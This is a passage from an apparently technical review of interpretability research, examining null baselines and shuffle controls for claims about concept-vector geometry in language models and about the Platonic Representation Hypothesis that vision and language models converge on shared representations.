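In response, Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines, but rejected one of the counterexamples. Golechha and colleagues had plotted emotion words and concluded that the opposites joy and sadness also appear perpendicular. Their plot used vectors for sadness and for emotions in general, but none for joy. When Park estimated a joy vector from the same word lists, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22. The theory predicts a positive value for two concepts with a common parent. The cosine between the sadness vector and the vector from joy to sadness was 0.68, so those two were far from perpendicular.

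The later version of the paper adds three controls to test the right angles. The first replaces each parent with a randomly chosen concept. The second shuffles the unembedding vectors among the words, which makes every concept meaningless but keeps each child's words a subset of its parent's. The third repeats the analysis with a separate random 70% of the words for each concept, so that the child's sample no longer lies inside the parent's.

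The calculation for independent vectors extends to all these cases. The table assumes the child has 40% as many words as the parent.

| Choice of words | Expected cosine for random vectors |
|---|---|
| Child's words all in the parent's set | 0 |
| Separate 70% samples of child and parent | −0.21 |
| Unrelated parent with no words in common | −0.53 |

The random-parent control gave cosines far from zero, which Park and colleagues took as a sign that high dimension alone does not explain the right angles. But pure noise gives a cosine of −0.53 in this control, because the step to the child is the child's vector minus the parent's, which points partly away from the parent unless the two vectors share a component. When the child's words are a subset of the parent's, the vectors share a component even if the words have no meaning.

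The shuffled control is more informative. With all the words, the shuffled vectors also gave right angles, as the calculation predicts. With separate 70% samples, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones, so set inclusion cannot explain the real result. Park and colleagues stress that a cosine of −0.2 is far from trivial in so many dimensions, and it is close to the −0.21 expected from noise when the two samples only partly overlap.

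The result still does not show that the right angles depend on the hierarchy. Suppose a researcher divides the real animal words into random groups and treats them as child concepts. All the groups share what animal words have in common, and this cancels when the researcher subtracts the parent's vector. If the common component accounts for 90% of the squared length of the estimated parent vector, the expected cosine with separate samples is only −0.07, so the random groups would also look nearly perpendicular to the parent.

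Real children differ from their parent by more than noise, but much of the orthogonality may still be automatic. If the children divide the parent's words among themselves, the steps from the parent's mean to the children's means average zero when weighted by size, and so do the steps' dot products with the parent's mean, however the words are divided. A strict test would shuffle words only among children of the same parent and check whether the real steps are closer to perpendicular to the parent's mean than the shuffled ones. None of the three controls does this. The right angles survive the objection about set inclusion, but whether they depend on the semantic hierarchy is untested.

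### What the challenge leaves standing

The theorem is unaffected because it is conditional on perfect concept vectors existing. Park and colleagues' evidence that approximate ones exist is stronger than their evidence for right angles. They estimated each noun concept's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it, on a scale where words with the attribute should score 1 in theory and all others 0. The held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. After shuffling, the held-out words also fell to about 0.

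One weakness is that the word lists include plurals and capitalized versions. A random split can put "dog" in one part and "Dogs" in the other, and their vectors may be similar for reasons unrelated to the category. If a meaningless category contained four forms of every word, and any two forms of the same word had a cosine of 0.5, held-out forms would average about 0.51 on the same scale, with the plain mean as the concept vector. Even if all four forms had identical vectors, the average would be only 0.68, so repeated forms alone are unlikely to explain values near 1. Keeping all forms of a word on the same side of the split would settle whether they explain the result.

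Similarity between sibling concepts, such as bird and mammal, also survives. Concepts close together in WordNet had similar vectors in the real data. Shuffling the unembeddings made siblings nearly perpendicular, but parents and children stayed similar because they still shared words.

The intervention by Park and colleagues measures the same geometry in terms of probabilities, so it is not an independent test. They added the unit vector from plant to animal to the activation after the last layer, where the change in a logit difference is just a dot product between fixed vectors. This raised the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average, while the average difference between reptile and mammal words changed by only −0.06. But the standard deviation of that second change was 1.2, and a shift of 1.2 multiplies the odds between two words by 3.3. An unrelated direction would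 also give an average near zero with a similar spread, because two random words differ by about 1.4 standard units along any direction in whitened coordinates.

The claim is also narrow in scope. Park and colleagues' whitening applies only to the final layer, and *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that their method needs single-token concepts. For example, the method cannot place Babe Ruth among baseball players.

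### Hierarchy from word counts

If part of the structure is real, it may come from simple statistics of text. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words closer together in WordNet occur near each other more often. They model the similarity between two words as a function of the number of steps $t$ between them in the tree. For a small family of organism words, the fitted function was

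$$f(t) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235\,t},$$

which gives 0.57 for a word and its parent and 0.17 for two siblings.

They prove that in a regular binary tree, any positive, steadily decreasing function produces a first principal axis that reflects only depth, followed by axes that separate the broad branches before the narrow ones. In the organism example, one axis separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The axes take this form because swapping the two branches below a node leaves all the distances unchanged, so each axis can either stay the same or reverse sign under the swap. Contrasts between larger branches have larger eigenvalues because they involve more pairs of similar words.

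Nava and Wyart sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet and measured how much the top $k$ axes of the real vectors overlapped with the predicted axes. A random subspace would have an average overlap of $k/15$. The overlap was substantially higher for both word2vec-style embeddings and Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors than for vectors with shuffled labels. The conclusions were similar with and without whitening, so whitening cannot explain this pattern.

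Their shuffle scatters the words over the whole tree, so an embedding that separated only plants from animals might well match the tree better than the shuffled version. Shuffling words only within each main branch would show whether the embedding also matches the finer levels.

In the vectors built only from the fitted similarity function, the steps from parent to child were also nearly perpendicular to the parents, though not exactly, even without noise. Nava and Wyart conclude that the right angles don't require a mechanism devoted to hierarchy. The comparison supports this because their model contains only pairwise similarities. It doesn't show that Gemma learned the geometry this way, since their theory doesn't cover how transformers train. Their control with shuffled parents adds little, because steps from unrelated parents are far from perpendicular even for random vectors.

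### Parallel directions in a task with a hidden rule

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* tests whether a model represents an abstract variable in the same way across situations. In its task, the model sees one of four nonsense words, chooses left or right, and receives a reward if correct. Occasionally, a hidden change of context reverses the correct answer for all four words. A model that infers the change after one error can answer correctly for the other words before it has seen them in the new context. The paper divides sessions by whether the model's first answers for those other words were correct more often than chance.

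Two contexts, two responses and two rewards give eight trial conditions. To measure how consistently the model represents context, the analysis pairs each of the four average vectors in one context with one in the other and draws an arrow between them. The parallelism score is the mean cosine between the four arrows for the best of the 24 possible pairings, and it is 1 if the arrows are parallel. Just before a new word appeared, the score for context was about 0.60 in sessions without inference and 0.70 in sessions with it.

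The null for this score randomly shuffles each condition's coordinates separately, which also destroys what the conditions have in common. Suppose the averages of two conditions are (10, 1, 0) and (10, 2, 0). The shared 10 cancels, and the arrow between them is (0, 1, 0). After shuffling, the averages might be (1, 10, 0) and (0, 2, 10), and the arrow becomes (−1, −8, 10). This arrow mostly reflects the 10s, which no longer cancel because they are in different positions.

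Applying principal component analysis first reduces this problem, because it normally subtracts the overall mean. But the remaining coordinates still have very unequal variances. The real conditions all vary mainly along the same few axes, while the separate reorderings scatter that variation over different axes. Arrows confined to the same few axes have larger cosines by chance, so the surrogates will tend to be less parallel than they should be. A score above this null is weak evidence for an abstract code, because it shows that the conditions share some coordinates or axes, which nearly any set of activations would.

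The comparison between sessions with and without inference avoids this problem because it keeps all the vectors and shuffles only the session labels. However, the open-weight sessions come from 11 models of different sizes. Larger models showed inference more often (correlation 0.83 with the logarithm of size) and tended to have stronger context geometry. Because a free shuffle moves labels between models, differences between models could produce the result. Shuffling labels only within each model would rule out this explanation.

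The interventions don't rely on either shuffle. Training the models only to make the arrows parallel raised the share of sessions with inference from 16% to 43%. This supports a causal role for the geometry, but the training used the true context, response and reward of every trial. Training with shuffled condition labels would show how much of the gain comes from parallel arrows in general and how much from task information. The link between parallelism and inference is promising, but the absolute level of parallelism has not passed a null that preserves the conditions' shared structure.

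### Do concepts avoid high-variance directions?

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal tried to use whitening to transfer concept directions from one language to another (*Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, 2026). As a control, they kept the eigenvalues of the unembedding covariance but replaced its eigenvectors with random ones. Across 68 combinations of models and language pairs, real whitening beat a method without whitening 50.3% of the time, and the randomized version did so 51.0% of the time. The real eigenvectors therefore brought no measurable benefit. But neither version was usefully better than the method without whitening, so this is weak evidence against Park and colleagues' coordinates for other purposes.

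The next analysis measured how concept vectors spread over the principal axes of the unembedding vectors. Let $C(k)$ be the share of a concept vector's squared length on the top $k$ axes, and $V(k)$ the share of the total variance on those axes. The score is the signed area between the curve of $C$ against $V$ and the diagonal $C = V$. A negative score means the concept lies mostly in low-variance directions. Across 17 models and 27 concepts, such as male versus female and country versus capital, the average score was −0.28.

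The chance level for this score is below zero. A random direction has, on average, an equal share of its squared length on each axis, so the average $C(k)$ is $k/d$. $V(k)$ is larger than $k/d$ because the axes are in order of decreasing variance. With eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1, the top axis has two thirds of the variance but an average of only one third of a random vector's squared length. In the nine Qwen models, random vectors scored between −0.16 and −0.21.

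Differences between average activations still scored lower than random vectors in all nine of those models, by 0.05 to 0.21. Another measure, which covers all 17 models, is the value of $V$ at which a vector reaches half of its squared length. This value was at least 0.078 higher for concept vectors than for random vectors in 14 models, about the same in two, and 0.116 lower in one.

Subtraction could produce this pattern, because it cancels whatever the two words in a pair share, including large components along the main axes. Acharya and colleagues tried to rule this out with sparse autoencoder features and linear classifiers, which involve no subtraction, but the margin over random vectors is smallest in these cases. The classifier directions in Qwen2.5-3B scored −0.185, against −0.175 for random vectors. The reported p-value below $10^{-15}$ evidently comes from a test against zero rather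 than against random vectors. The autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B scored −0.23 to −0.24, compared with −0.21 for Qwen2.5-14B's random vectors, which have nearly the same halfway point as Gemma's.

A null made from real tokens tests only part of the claim. In four models, Acharya and colleagues built concept directions from the unembedding vectors themselves and compared them with differences between 1,000 random pairs of tokens. The random pairs averaged between −0.07 and −0.12, while the concepts averaged between 0.05 and 0.10. Here the concepts tend to lie along high-variance directions. This null keeps the real distribution of token vectors, but it does not match the pairs for word frequency or type. The random tokens may include fragments and symbols, while the concepts use ordinary words. Each concept direction also averages up to 228 pairs, while each random difference comes from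 a single pair.

Randomly swapping the two words within each pair would remove only the consistent direction of the concept, keeping the words, their frequencies and the averaging. The same swap would work for activations, which the main claim is about. In most of the models, concepts measured as differences of activations avoid high-variance directions, but without this control, the subtraction itself could be the cause.

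### Circles of weekdays and maps of the world

Engels and colleagues earlier reported that language models place weekdays and months on circles, and Gurnee and Tegmark found directions that encode latitude, longitude and dates. As with hierarchies, word counts could explain these findings. According to Nava and Wyart, Karkada and colleagues argue that circles and maps arise when the rate at which two words occur together depends on a continuous property, such as season or location.

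The circle follows from a short calculation. Suppose the similarity of two months depends only on the number of months $s$ between them, counted around the year, and call it $f(s)$. Every row of the 12 × 12 similarity matrix is then a shifted copy of the first. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are waves that fit a whole number of times into the year, and a wave with $k$ cycles has the eigenvalue

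$$\lambda_k = \sum_{j=0}^{11} f(s_j) \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k j}{12}\right),$$

where $s_j$ is the shorter way round the year between January and the month $j$ places later. If similarity halves with each month, $\lambda_1$ is 1.98 and $\lambda_2$ is 0.98. Apart from the constant pattern, the leading axes are a sine and a cosine with one cycle per year, and together they place the months on a circle.

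A circle of this kind is a real property of the vectors, and it should be easy to distinguish from the geometry of a random-weight network, which has no learned similarities. It is harder to show that the circle is closed. Months on a line whose similarity falls with distance also form an arch along the first two principal axes, and an arch can look like part of a circle. Shuffling the names can't rule out an arch, just as it can't rule out a straight line. The distance between December and January, or between Sunday and Monday, does separate the two shapes, because it is the largest distance of all on an arch but no larger than that between other neighbours on a circle.

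The seven weekdays provide little data for such tests. If the statistic ignores where the week starts and which way it runs, there are only $6!/2 = 360$ distinct orders, so the p-value cannot fall below about 0.003. Covariance-matched surrogates could test whether the points lie on a ring or fill the plane, but seven points are too few to estimate a covariance well.

For maps, the main danger is spatial autocorrelation. Nearby cities share a country, a language and many of the words around their names. A linear classifier that only recognized countries could estimate longitude fairly well, so the model would appear to have a map if the test cities came from the same countries as the training cities. Holding out whole countries makes it harder for the classifier to succeed this way. A researcher could also generate random maps that vary as smoothly as longitude over the same cities, as brain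 researchers do for the cortex, and try to predict them from the activations. If those predictions are nearly as accurate, the success with longitude reflects clusters of neighbouring places and not a map with axes of its own.

The word-count explanation makes both circles and maps plausible, but it does not settle whether they would pass these tests. Passing would establish that the shape exists, but not that the model computes with it, because pairwise word statistics alone can produce the same shape.

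## Do different networks share a geometry once chance similarity is removed?

If the geometry of a representation comes from the statistics of the training data, networks that learn about the same world should develop similar geometries. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed a strong version of this claim, that neural networks with different architectures, objectives and training data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one learns only from images and another only from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and sentences as the shadows of real objects.

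Huh and colleagues argue partly from an idealized case in which every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one sentence. Contrastive learning then produces vectors whose dot products measure how much more often two observations occur together than chance would predict. These rates are the same for images and sentences, so both networks end up with the same distances between events. Real captions leave out most of what an image contains, and the researchers expected this to limit the similarity.

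Huh and colleagues gave language models captions from Wikipedia and gave vision models the matching images. Language models that were better at predicting text had geometries more similar to those of the vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, where 1 means perfect agreement, and they left open whether that is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

### Two measures of similarity

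The coordinates of two networks don't correspond to each other and may differ in number. Researchers therefore compare how items relate to each other in one network with how the same items relate in the other.

The 0.16 comes from mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which is the average share of an item's $k$ nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common, so it uses only the closest items.

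Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of items. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two networks' tables of vectors, with one row per item and the mean subtracted from every row. The tables of dot products between items are $A = XX^\top$ and $B = YY^\top$, and

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} B_{ij}^2}}.$$

This is the cosine between the two tables when each is written as one long list of numbers. It equals 1 if the tables are proportional, and rotating or uniformly stretching either network's vectors doesn't change it.

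### Chance levels far from zero

The chance level of neighbour overlap, $k/(n-1)$, is close to zero however wide the networks are. The chance level of CKA is less obvious. Suppose a researcher shuffles the items of the second network. Subtracting the mean makes the entries of $B$ add up to zero, so the diagonal adds up to $\mathrm{tr}(B)$ and the rest to $-\mathrm{tr}(B)$. Averaged over all shuffles, each diagonal entry is $\mathrm{tr}(B)/n$ and each other entry is $-\mathrm{tr}(B)/(n(n-1))$. The entries of $A$ have the same two sums, so the average numerator is

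$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(A)\,\mathrm{tr}(B)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(A)\,\mathrm{tr}(B)}{n(n-1)} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(A)\,\mathrm{tr}(B)}{n-1}.$$

Dividing by the denominator of CKA, which shuffling doesn't change, gives

$$E[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{P_X P_Y}}{n-1},$$

where $P_X$ and $P_Y$ are the participation ratios of the two samples. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, use this formula to analyse the dispute over the hypothesis.

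For $n$ isotropic Gaussian vectors in $d$ dimensions, the sample participation ratio is about $(n-1)d/(n+d)$. Two unrelated sets of such vectors therefore have an expected CKA of about

$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,024 items, chance similarity is 0.43 for 768 dimensions and 0.8 for 4,096 dimensions, so wider networks look more alike even if they have nothing in common.

Real activations are anisotropic, so their chance level is usually lower. If both samples have a participation ratio of 40, the chance level is 0.04, whatever the width. But effective dimension often grows with width. In two families of vision models, Gröger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between the combined width of two models and the CKA score required to exceed chance.

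The same inflation affects comparisons of related networks. Gröger and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of items and a fixed true similarity, the measured CKA of Gaussian representations approaches 1 as the width grows. At large widths, the items become nearly perpendicular to one another, so both networks' tables of dot products approach a multiple of the identity matrix. Debiased CKA avoids most of this inflation by leaving out each item's dot product with itself, and its chance level is exactly zero.

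### Calibrating the best layer pair

Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model should match which layer of a vision model, so Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. If one model has 32 layers and the other has 24, this is the largest of 768 scores, and it tends to be high even if none of the layers are related. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and so more chances of a high score. When Gröger and colleagues simulated networks from pure noise, the highest CKA rose with the number of layers.

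Their calibration corrects for width and for the search over layers at the same time:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and take the maximum, $T_{\text{real}}$.
2. Draw one random shuffle of the items and apply it to every layer of the second model.
3. Recompute the score for every pair of layers and take the maximum again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times.
5. Pool the real maximum with the shuffled ones and find the threshold $\tau$ that about 5% of them exceed.
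6. Rescale the real maximum:

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T_{\text{real}} - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right).$$

The surrogates must go through the same search as the real data, or the threshold would be too low. Within each surrogate, every layer must also get the same shuffle. Neighbouring layers of a network resemble each other, so the 768 scores tend to rise and fall together. Shuffling each layer separately would destroy this dependence and change how high the maximum gets by chance.

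The rescaling keeps perfect similarity at 1 and sets anything at or below the threshold to 0. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.56 if the threshold is 0.1, but only 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5. The computation is fast for both measures because the dot products and neighbour lists need computing only once. With 200 shuffles, a pair of layers took 20 milliseconds for CKA and 52 for neighbour overlap.

Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of models, comparing each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's capability. Procrustes similarity measures how closely one set of vectors fits the other after the best rotation, and they computed it for only 48 of the pairs.

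| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging only on which items are close to each other. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, because networks that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours.

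All 204 pairs were significantly more similar than shuffled pairs on both CKA and neighbour overlap, so global similarity remained after calibration. But calibration weakened the evidence that global similarity grows with capability. This is less of a problem for the original study than it may seem, because Huh and colleagues had found only a weak trend with CKA and relied on neighbour overlap for that reason, as Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave*. The 204 pairs also provide far fewer than 204 independent observations, since the 12 language models come from only three families.

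Gröger and colleagues also conclude that the distances between neighbouring items differ across networks. They base this on a version of CKA that counts only very close items as similar, which showed no significant alignment for most pairs of networks after calibration. But the raw scores were near 1, which means that almost every item counted as similar only to itself. This left the measure with very little to compare, so the lack of significant alignment is weak evidence that the distances differ.

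### Can calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues argue that the CKA trend may disappear because the calibration is applied to the maximum score across layer pairs. The chance level of CKA differs between layers because their participation ratios differ, and the threshold for the maximum follows the layer pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest observed score. A model can therefore lose much of its score because of a high-dimensional layer outside the best-matching pair.

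Suppose a small model's best layer pair scores 0.50, a large model's scores 0.55, and the threshold for either pair alone is 0.10. Calibrating each pair alone gives 0.44 for the small model and 0.50 for the large one, so the large model still scores higher. But suppose the highest threshold anywhere in the small model is 0.20 and the highest in the large model is 0.35. Calibrating each model's maximum score against these thresholds gives 0.38 for the small model and 0.31 for the large one, which reverses the order.

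Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. For each family and each vision model, they computed the rank correlation between the language models' size and their CKA with the vision model. They then averaged these correlations over the vision models.

| Family | Raw maximum | Calibrated maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
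| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of size and the threshold by only 0.006, and the trend remained after chance similarity was removed. Shi and colleagues could predict the thresholds from each model's participation ratios, without comparing any models. Together with the raw scores, these predictions gave a definite order for 352 of the 357 comparisons involving Pythia models, and the order was correct every time.

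When they fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. This is the best evidence that the search over layers matters. However, LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each have only three sizes, which can be ordered in six ways, so no trend in either family can have a p-value below 1/6. They also predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would survive if they calibrated each layer pair before taking the maximum, but it still reversed, to −0.88, so calibrating in the wrong order does not fully explain the reversal in that family.

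Gröger and colleagues' threshold is still valid for testing the null hypothesis that the two models are unrelated. But researchers run into trouble when they use the calibrated score to measure how strongly two models match and compare that score across models, because the amount subtracted depends on layers that may be irrelevant to the match.

Whether global similarity grows with capability remains open, because two studies of debiased CKA conflict. Calibration should barely change debiased CKA, since its chance level is zero in every layer and its standard deviation under shuffling is about 0.0014 with 1,024 items. Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trends in debiased CKA by at most 0.06, but Gröger and colleagues reported that its correlation with capability fell from 0.65 to −0.01. The second study pooled all model families and used a different kind of correlation,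 but neither difference explains why subtracting such a small threshold would eliminate a correlation.

Preprocessing can matter even more. Huh and colleagues capped extreme activation values before scaling each vector to length 1. After Shi and colleagues subtracted the chance level, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap with the cap, and −1.00 and −0.92 without it. A few coordinates with very large values can dominate cosines, so the capped vectors may well be more meaningful. But the trend reverses for neighbour overlap as well as CKA, and shuffling the items cannot reveal this because the surrogates go through the same preprocessing as the data.

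### How local is the shared structure?

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are the nearest 1%. In a set that small, the nearest caption to one about a particular car may be about some other vehicle. Koepke and colleagues therefore kept the 1,024 original items but searched for their neighbours in a much larger collection. As the collection grew to 15 million items, the overlap between the 10 nearest neighbours in one vision model and those in one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With a single neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

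Overlap does not always fall as the collection grows. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. The overlap between vision and language also stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of a fixed number of neighbours. Among a million items, the advantage of stronger language models disappeared with 10 neighbours and came back with the nearest 1%.

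Suppose two networks sort $n$ items into the same $G$ equal categories, but choose each item's $k$ neighbours independently and at random from within its category. The expected overlap is then about $Gk/n$, which is $G$ times the chance level. With 16 categories of 64 items and 10 neighbours, it is $10/63$, or 0.16. The highest score of Huh and colleagues is therefore what two networks would get if they agreed only on 16 broad categories.

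The categories can't fully explain the overlap, though, because it would then halve whenever the collection doubled. Shi and colleagues measured the decline on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. In their results, a slope of −1 corresponds to this halving, and a slope of 0 means no decline.

| Type of pair | Slope |
|---|---|
| Unrelated networks, or a fixed list of categories | −1.00 |
| Vision model and language model | −0.57 |
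| Two vision models | −0.21 |
| Same language model, different random seeds | −0.01 |

The vision–language overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but it rose from about 2 to 14 times the chance level. Vision and language models evidently share some distinctions that appear only in larger sets, though many fewer than two vision models share. At 15 million items, an overlap of 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level of $10/15{,}000{,}000$. But Koepke and colleagues found that most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates, such as two crops of the same picture, so this ratio is weaker evidence of shared geometry than it seems.

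Shi and colleagues object that when the collection grows and $k$ stays fixed, the measure tests agreement at shorter distances, which at least partly explains the falling score. They are right, and overlaps are therefore comparable between studies only if $k/n$ is similar. But their objection hardly contradicts Koepke and colleagues, who use the decline to show that agreement is weaker at short distances.

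To examine the finer structure, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes, with detailed machine-written captions. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which computes the rank correlation between two models' lists of pairwise distances. Over all images, the correlation between a vision model and a language model was 51–58% of that between two vision models. Longer captions raised the correlation between vision and language models, but only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't seem to explain the rest of the gap.

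Within a single class, however, the correlation reached 77–85% of that between two vision models. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model arrange fine detail differently, and the sharp drop in neighbour overlap supports this. But the correlations show considerable agreement within classes, and the gap does not widen steadily as the comparison becomes finer.

They also tested whether alignment keeps rising with capability, using 55 language models that include recent ones. When they measured capability by reasoning and knowledge tests, the original trend predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than the average of those models would have. With measures closer to text prediction, the trend partly continued. The vision models in this test were all versions of DINOv2, which learns from images alone, so the levelling-off may partly reflect a limit of the vision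 models.

### Spanning trees and the lattice of criteria

Unlike neighbour overlap, CKA covers all distances instead of only the shortest, and it depends on their numerical values instead of only on which items are close. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences with a measure that covers the whole dataset but ignores the values. The measure is the share of links that two networks' minimum spanning trees have in common, where a minimum spanning tree is the set of $n-1$ links that connects all items with the smallest total length. Two unrelated trees would share an average of $2/n$ of their links, or about 0.002 for 1,024 items.

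After calibration, all 204 pairs of models were more similar than expected by chance, and larger models tended to have more similar spanning trees. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. They then gave a shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two networks. As they increased this penalty, the trend with model size gradually flattened for both spanning trees and neighbour overlap.

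Spanning trees capture less global structure than they appear to. Every item's link to its nearest neighbour must be in the tree. If one were missing, adding it would create a loop, and removing the item's other, longer link in that loop would shorten the tree. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links make up about 85% of each tree and 88% of the links that vision and language models share. This explains why the tree overlap of You and colleagues had a rank correlation of 0.97 with neighbour overlap.

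The remaining links join separate clusters, so they are the ones that test global structure. Their overlap exceeded chance in at least 93% of pairs, but its trend with model size was not significant (p = 0.23) in the only family for which Shi and colleagues report a test. The spanning trees therefore show some shared structure beyond nearest neighbours, but they do not show that it grows with model size.

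Shi and colleagues place all these measures in one ordering, which they call the Lattice Representation Hypothesis. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of networks that meets it also meets the other. Networks that agree on all distances agree on the order of the distances, and networks that agree on that order have the same neighbours and the same spanning tree. Having the same neighbours doesn't guarantee having the same tree, or vice versa. The studies can therefore reach different conclusions about the same models without any of them being wrong. This part of the proposal is more a classification than a hypothesis that data could refute, but it shows that a trend in neighbour overlap can't establish the Platonic claim, which concerns all distances.

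They also found that real vision and language models differ in which distances are larger, not just in the scale of those distances. Two networks can order all distances the same way and still have a low CKA if one network's distances are a curved function of the other's. Shi and colleagues proved that this happens to two contrastive learning methods in an idealized setting. It would have reconciled many of the results, but in the real models, allowing any increasing curve instead of a straight line explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch between distances.

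The newest evidence for global agreement comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which uses a different kind of vector. For each word or image class, it computes the change in a network's activations that most increases the network's tendency to produce that word or class. A single rotation fitted on some of the words approximately mapped one network's vectors onto another's, including those for words left out of the fitting. A rotation preserves every distance and angle, so this is a much stronger kind of match than shared neighbours. Testing on unseen words is essential because a rotation in thousands of dimensions has enough freedom to fit a few hundred unrelated vectors well. But a rotation that only matched broad categories, such as animals with animals, would also do better than chance on unseen words. Shuffling the words within each category before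 fitting would show how much of the match is finer than these broad categories.

The studies agree that vision and language models are more similar to each other than when the pairs are shuffled, on both global and local measures. They also agree that stronger language models in the original set share more of their nearest 1% of neighbours with vision models, at least with the original preprocessing. Nobody has shown that all distances between images and captions match across vision and language models, or that they are getting close to matching.

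### What shuffling the pairs cannot remove

Shuffling captions among images tests whether two networks' representations are related at all. This test is easy to pass, and networks can pass it for several reasons that have little to do with convergence.

Groups among the inputs, such as several images from the same article, call for a restricted permutation. Broad categories cause a similar problem of interpretation. In the example with 16 categories, the real overlap is 0.16, well above the 0.01 from a free shuffle. Shuffling captions only within each category would also give 0.16, leaving no excess. None of the studies used this null on the Wikipedia pairs, though it would directly test whether the similarity goes beyond categories.

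Two networks may also be similar because they received similar inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that representations depend on the evaluation data as well as the model, so alignment is unlikely to be a property of the models alone. Gröger and colleagues tested one such case by passing the same Gaussian inputs through two unrelated random networks. Raw CKA rose with width while calibrated CKA stayed at zero, and they concluded that calibration removes the similarity.

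That conclusion can't hold for all inputs. Suppose the inputs are isotropic with $p$ dimensions and each network is a random linear map to $d$ dimensions. With unlimited data, so that no sampling inflation remains, the CKA between the outputs is about

$$\frac{d}{p+d}.$$

The similarity between the outputs of two random maps is close to zero only if the inputs have many more dimensions than the outputs. With 100 input dimensions and 1,000 output dimensions, it is 0.91. Both maps then roughly preserve the distances among the inputs, so their outputs are similar, and a shuffle test will correctly detect this. Natural images vary mostly along a small number of directions, so two vision models could pass the test without having learned anything. Comparing them with copies that have random weights would reveal this. Gröger and colleagues attribute another remedy to Cui and colleagues (2022), which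 is to use regression to remove the similarity of the inputs before comparing the representations.

Symmetries in the inputs cause the opposite error, making equivalent networks look different. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four neurons that represent an angle. Each neuron's response peaks at its preferred angle and follows a cosine down to zero at 90° on either side. The preferred angles are 90° apart. The whole set can be rotated by any amount, and the four responses still determine the represented angle exactly.

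The neurons can also be tested with angles of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. If their preferred angles are the same four, each test angle activates one neuron, and the four activation vectors are perpendicular. If the preferred angles are shifted by 45°, each test angle activates two neurons equally, and the vectors of adjacent angles have a dot product of 0.5. The CKA between these two codes is 0.82. Four perpendicular vectors of equal length are all the same distance apart, so shuffling them doesn't change the distances, and every surrogate also has a CKA of 0.82. The calibrated score is therefore zero and the p-value is 1, although both codes carry the same information.

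Testing only four angles exaggerates the problem. A larger set would reveal some of the relationship, but the mismatch would remain. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that a symmetry of the inputs leaves all dot products unchanged only if it acts on the activation vectors as a rotation or reflection, and most nonlinear codes don't meet this condition. They also show that continued training can make a network drift among equally good codes, which changes its similarity to its earlier state but not its function.

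A researcher who knows the symmetry can allow for it by rotating one network's inputs through all possible angles and keeping the best match. This is another search, so the researcher has to repeat it for every surrogate.

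## Do sparse autoencoder features beat random baselines?

A sparse autoencoder searches for directions in activation space without a researcher choosing the concepts first. It is a small network that rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j.$$

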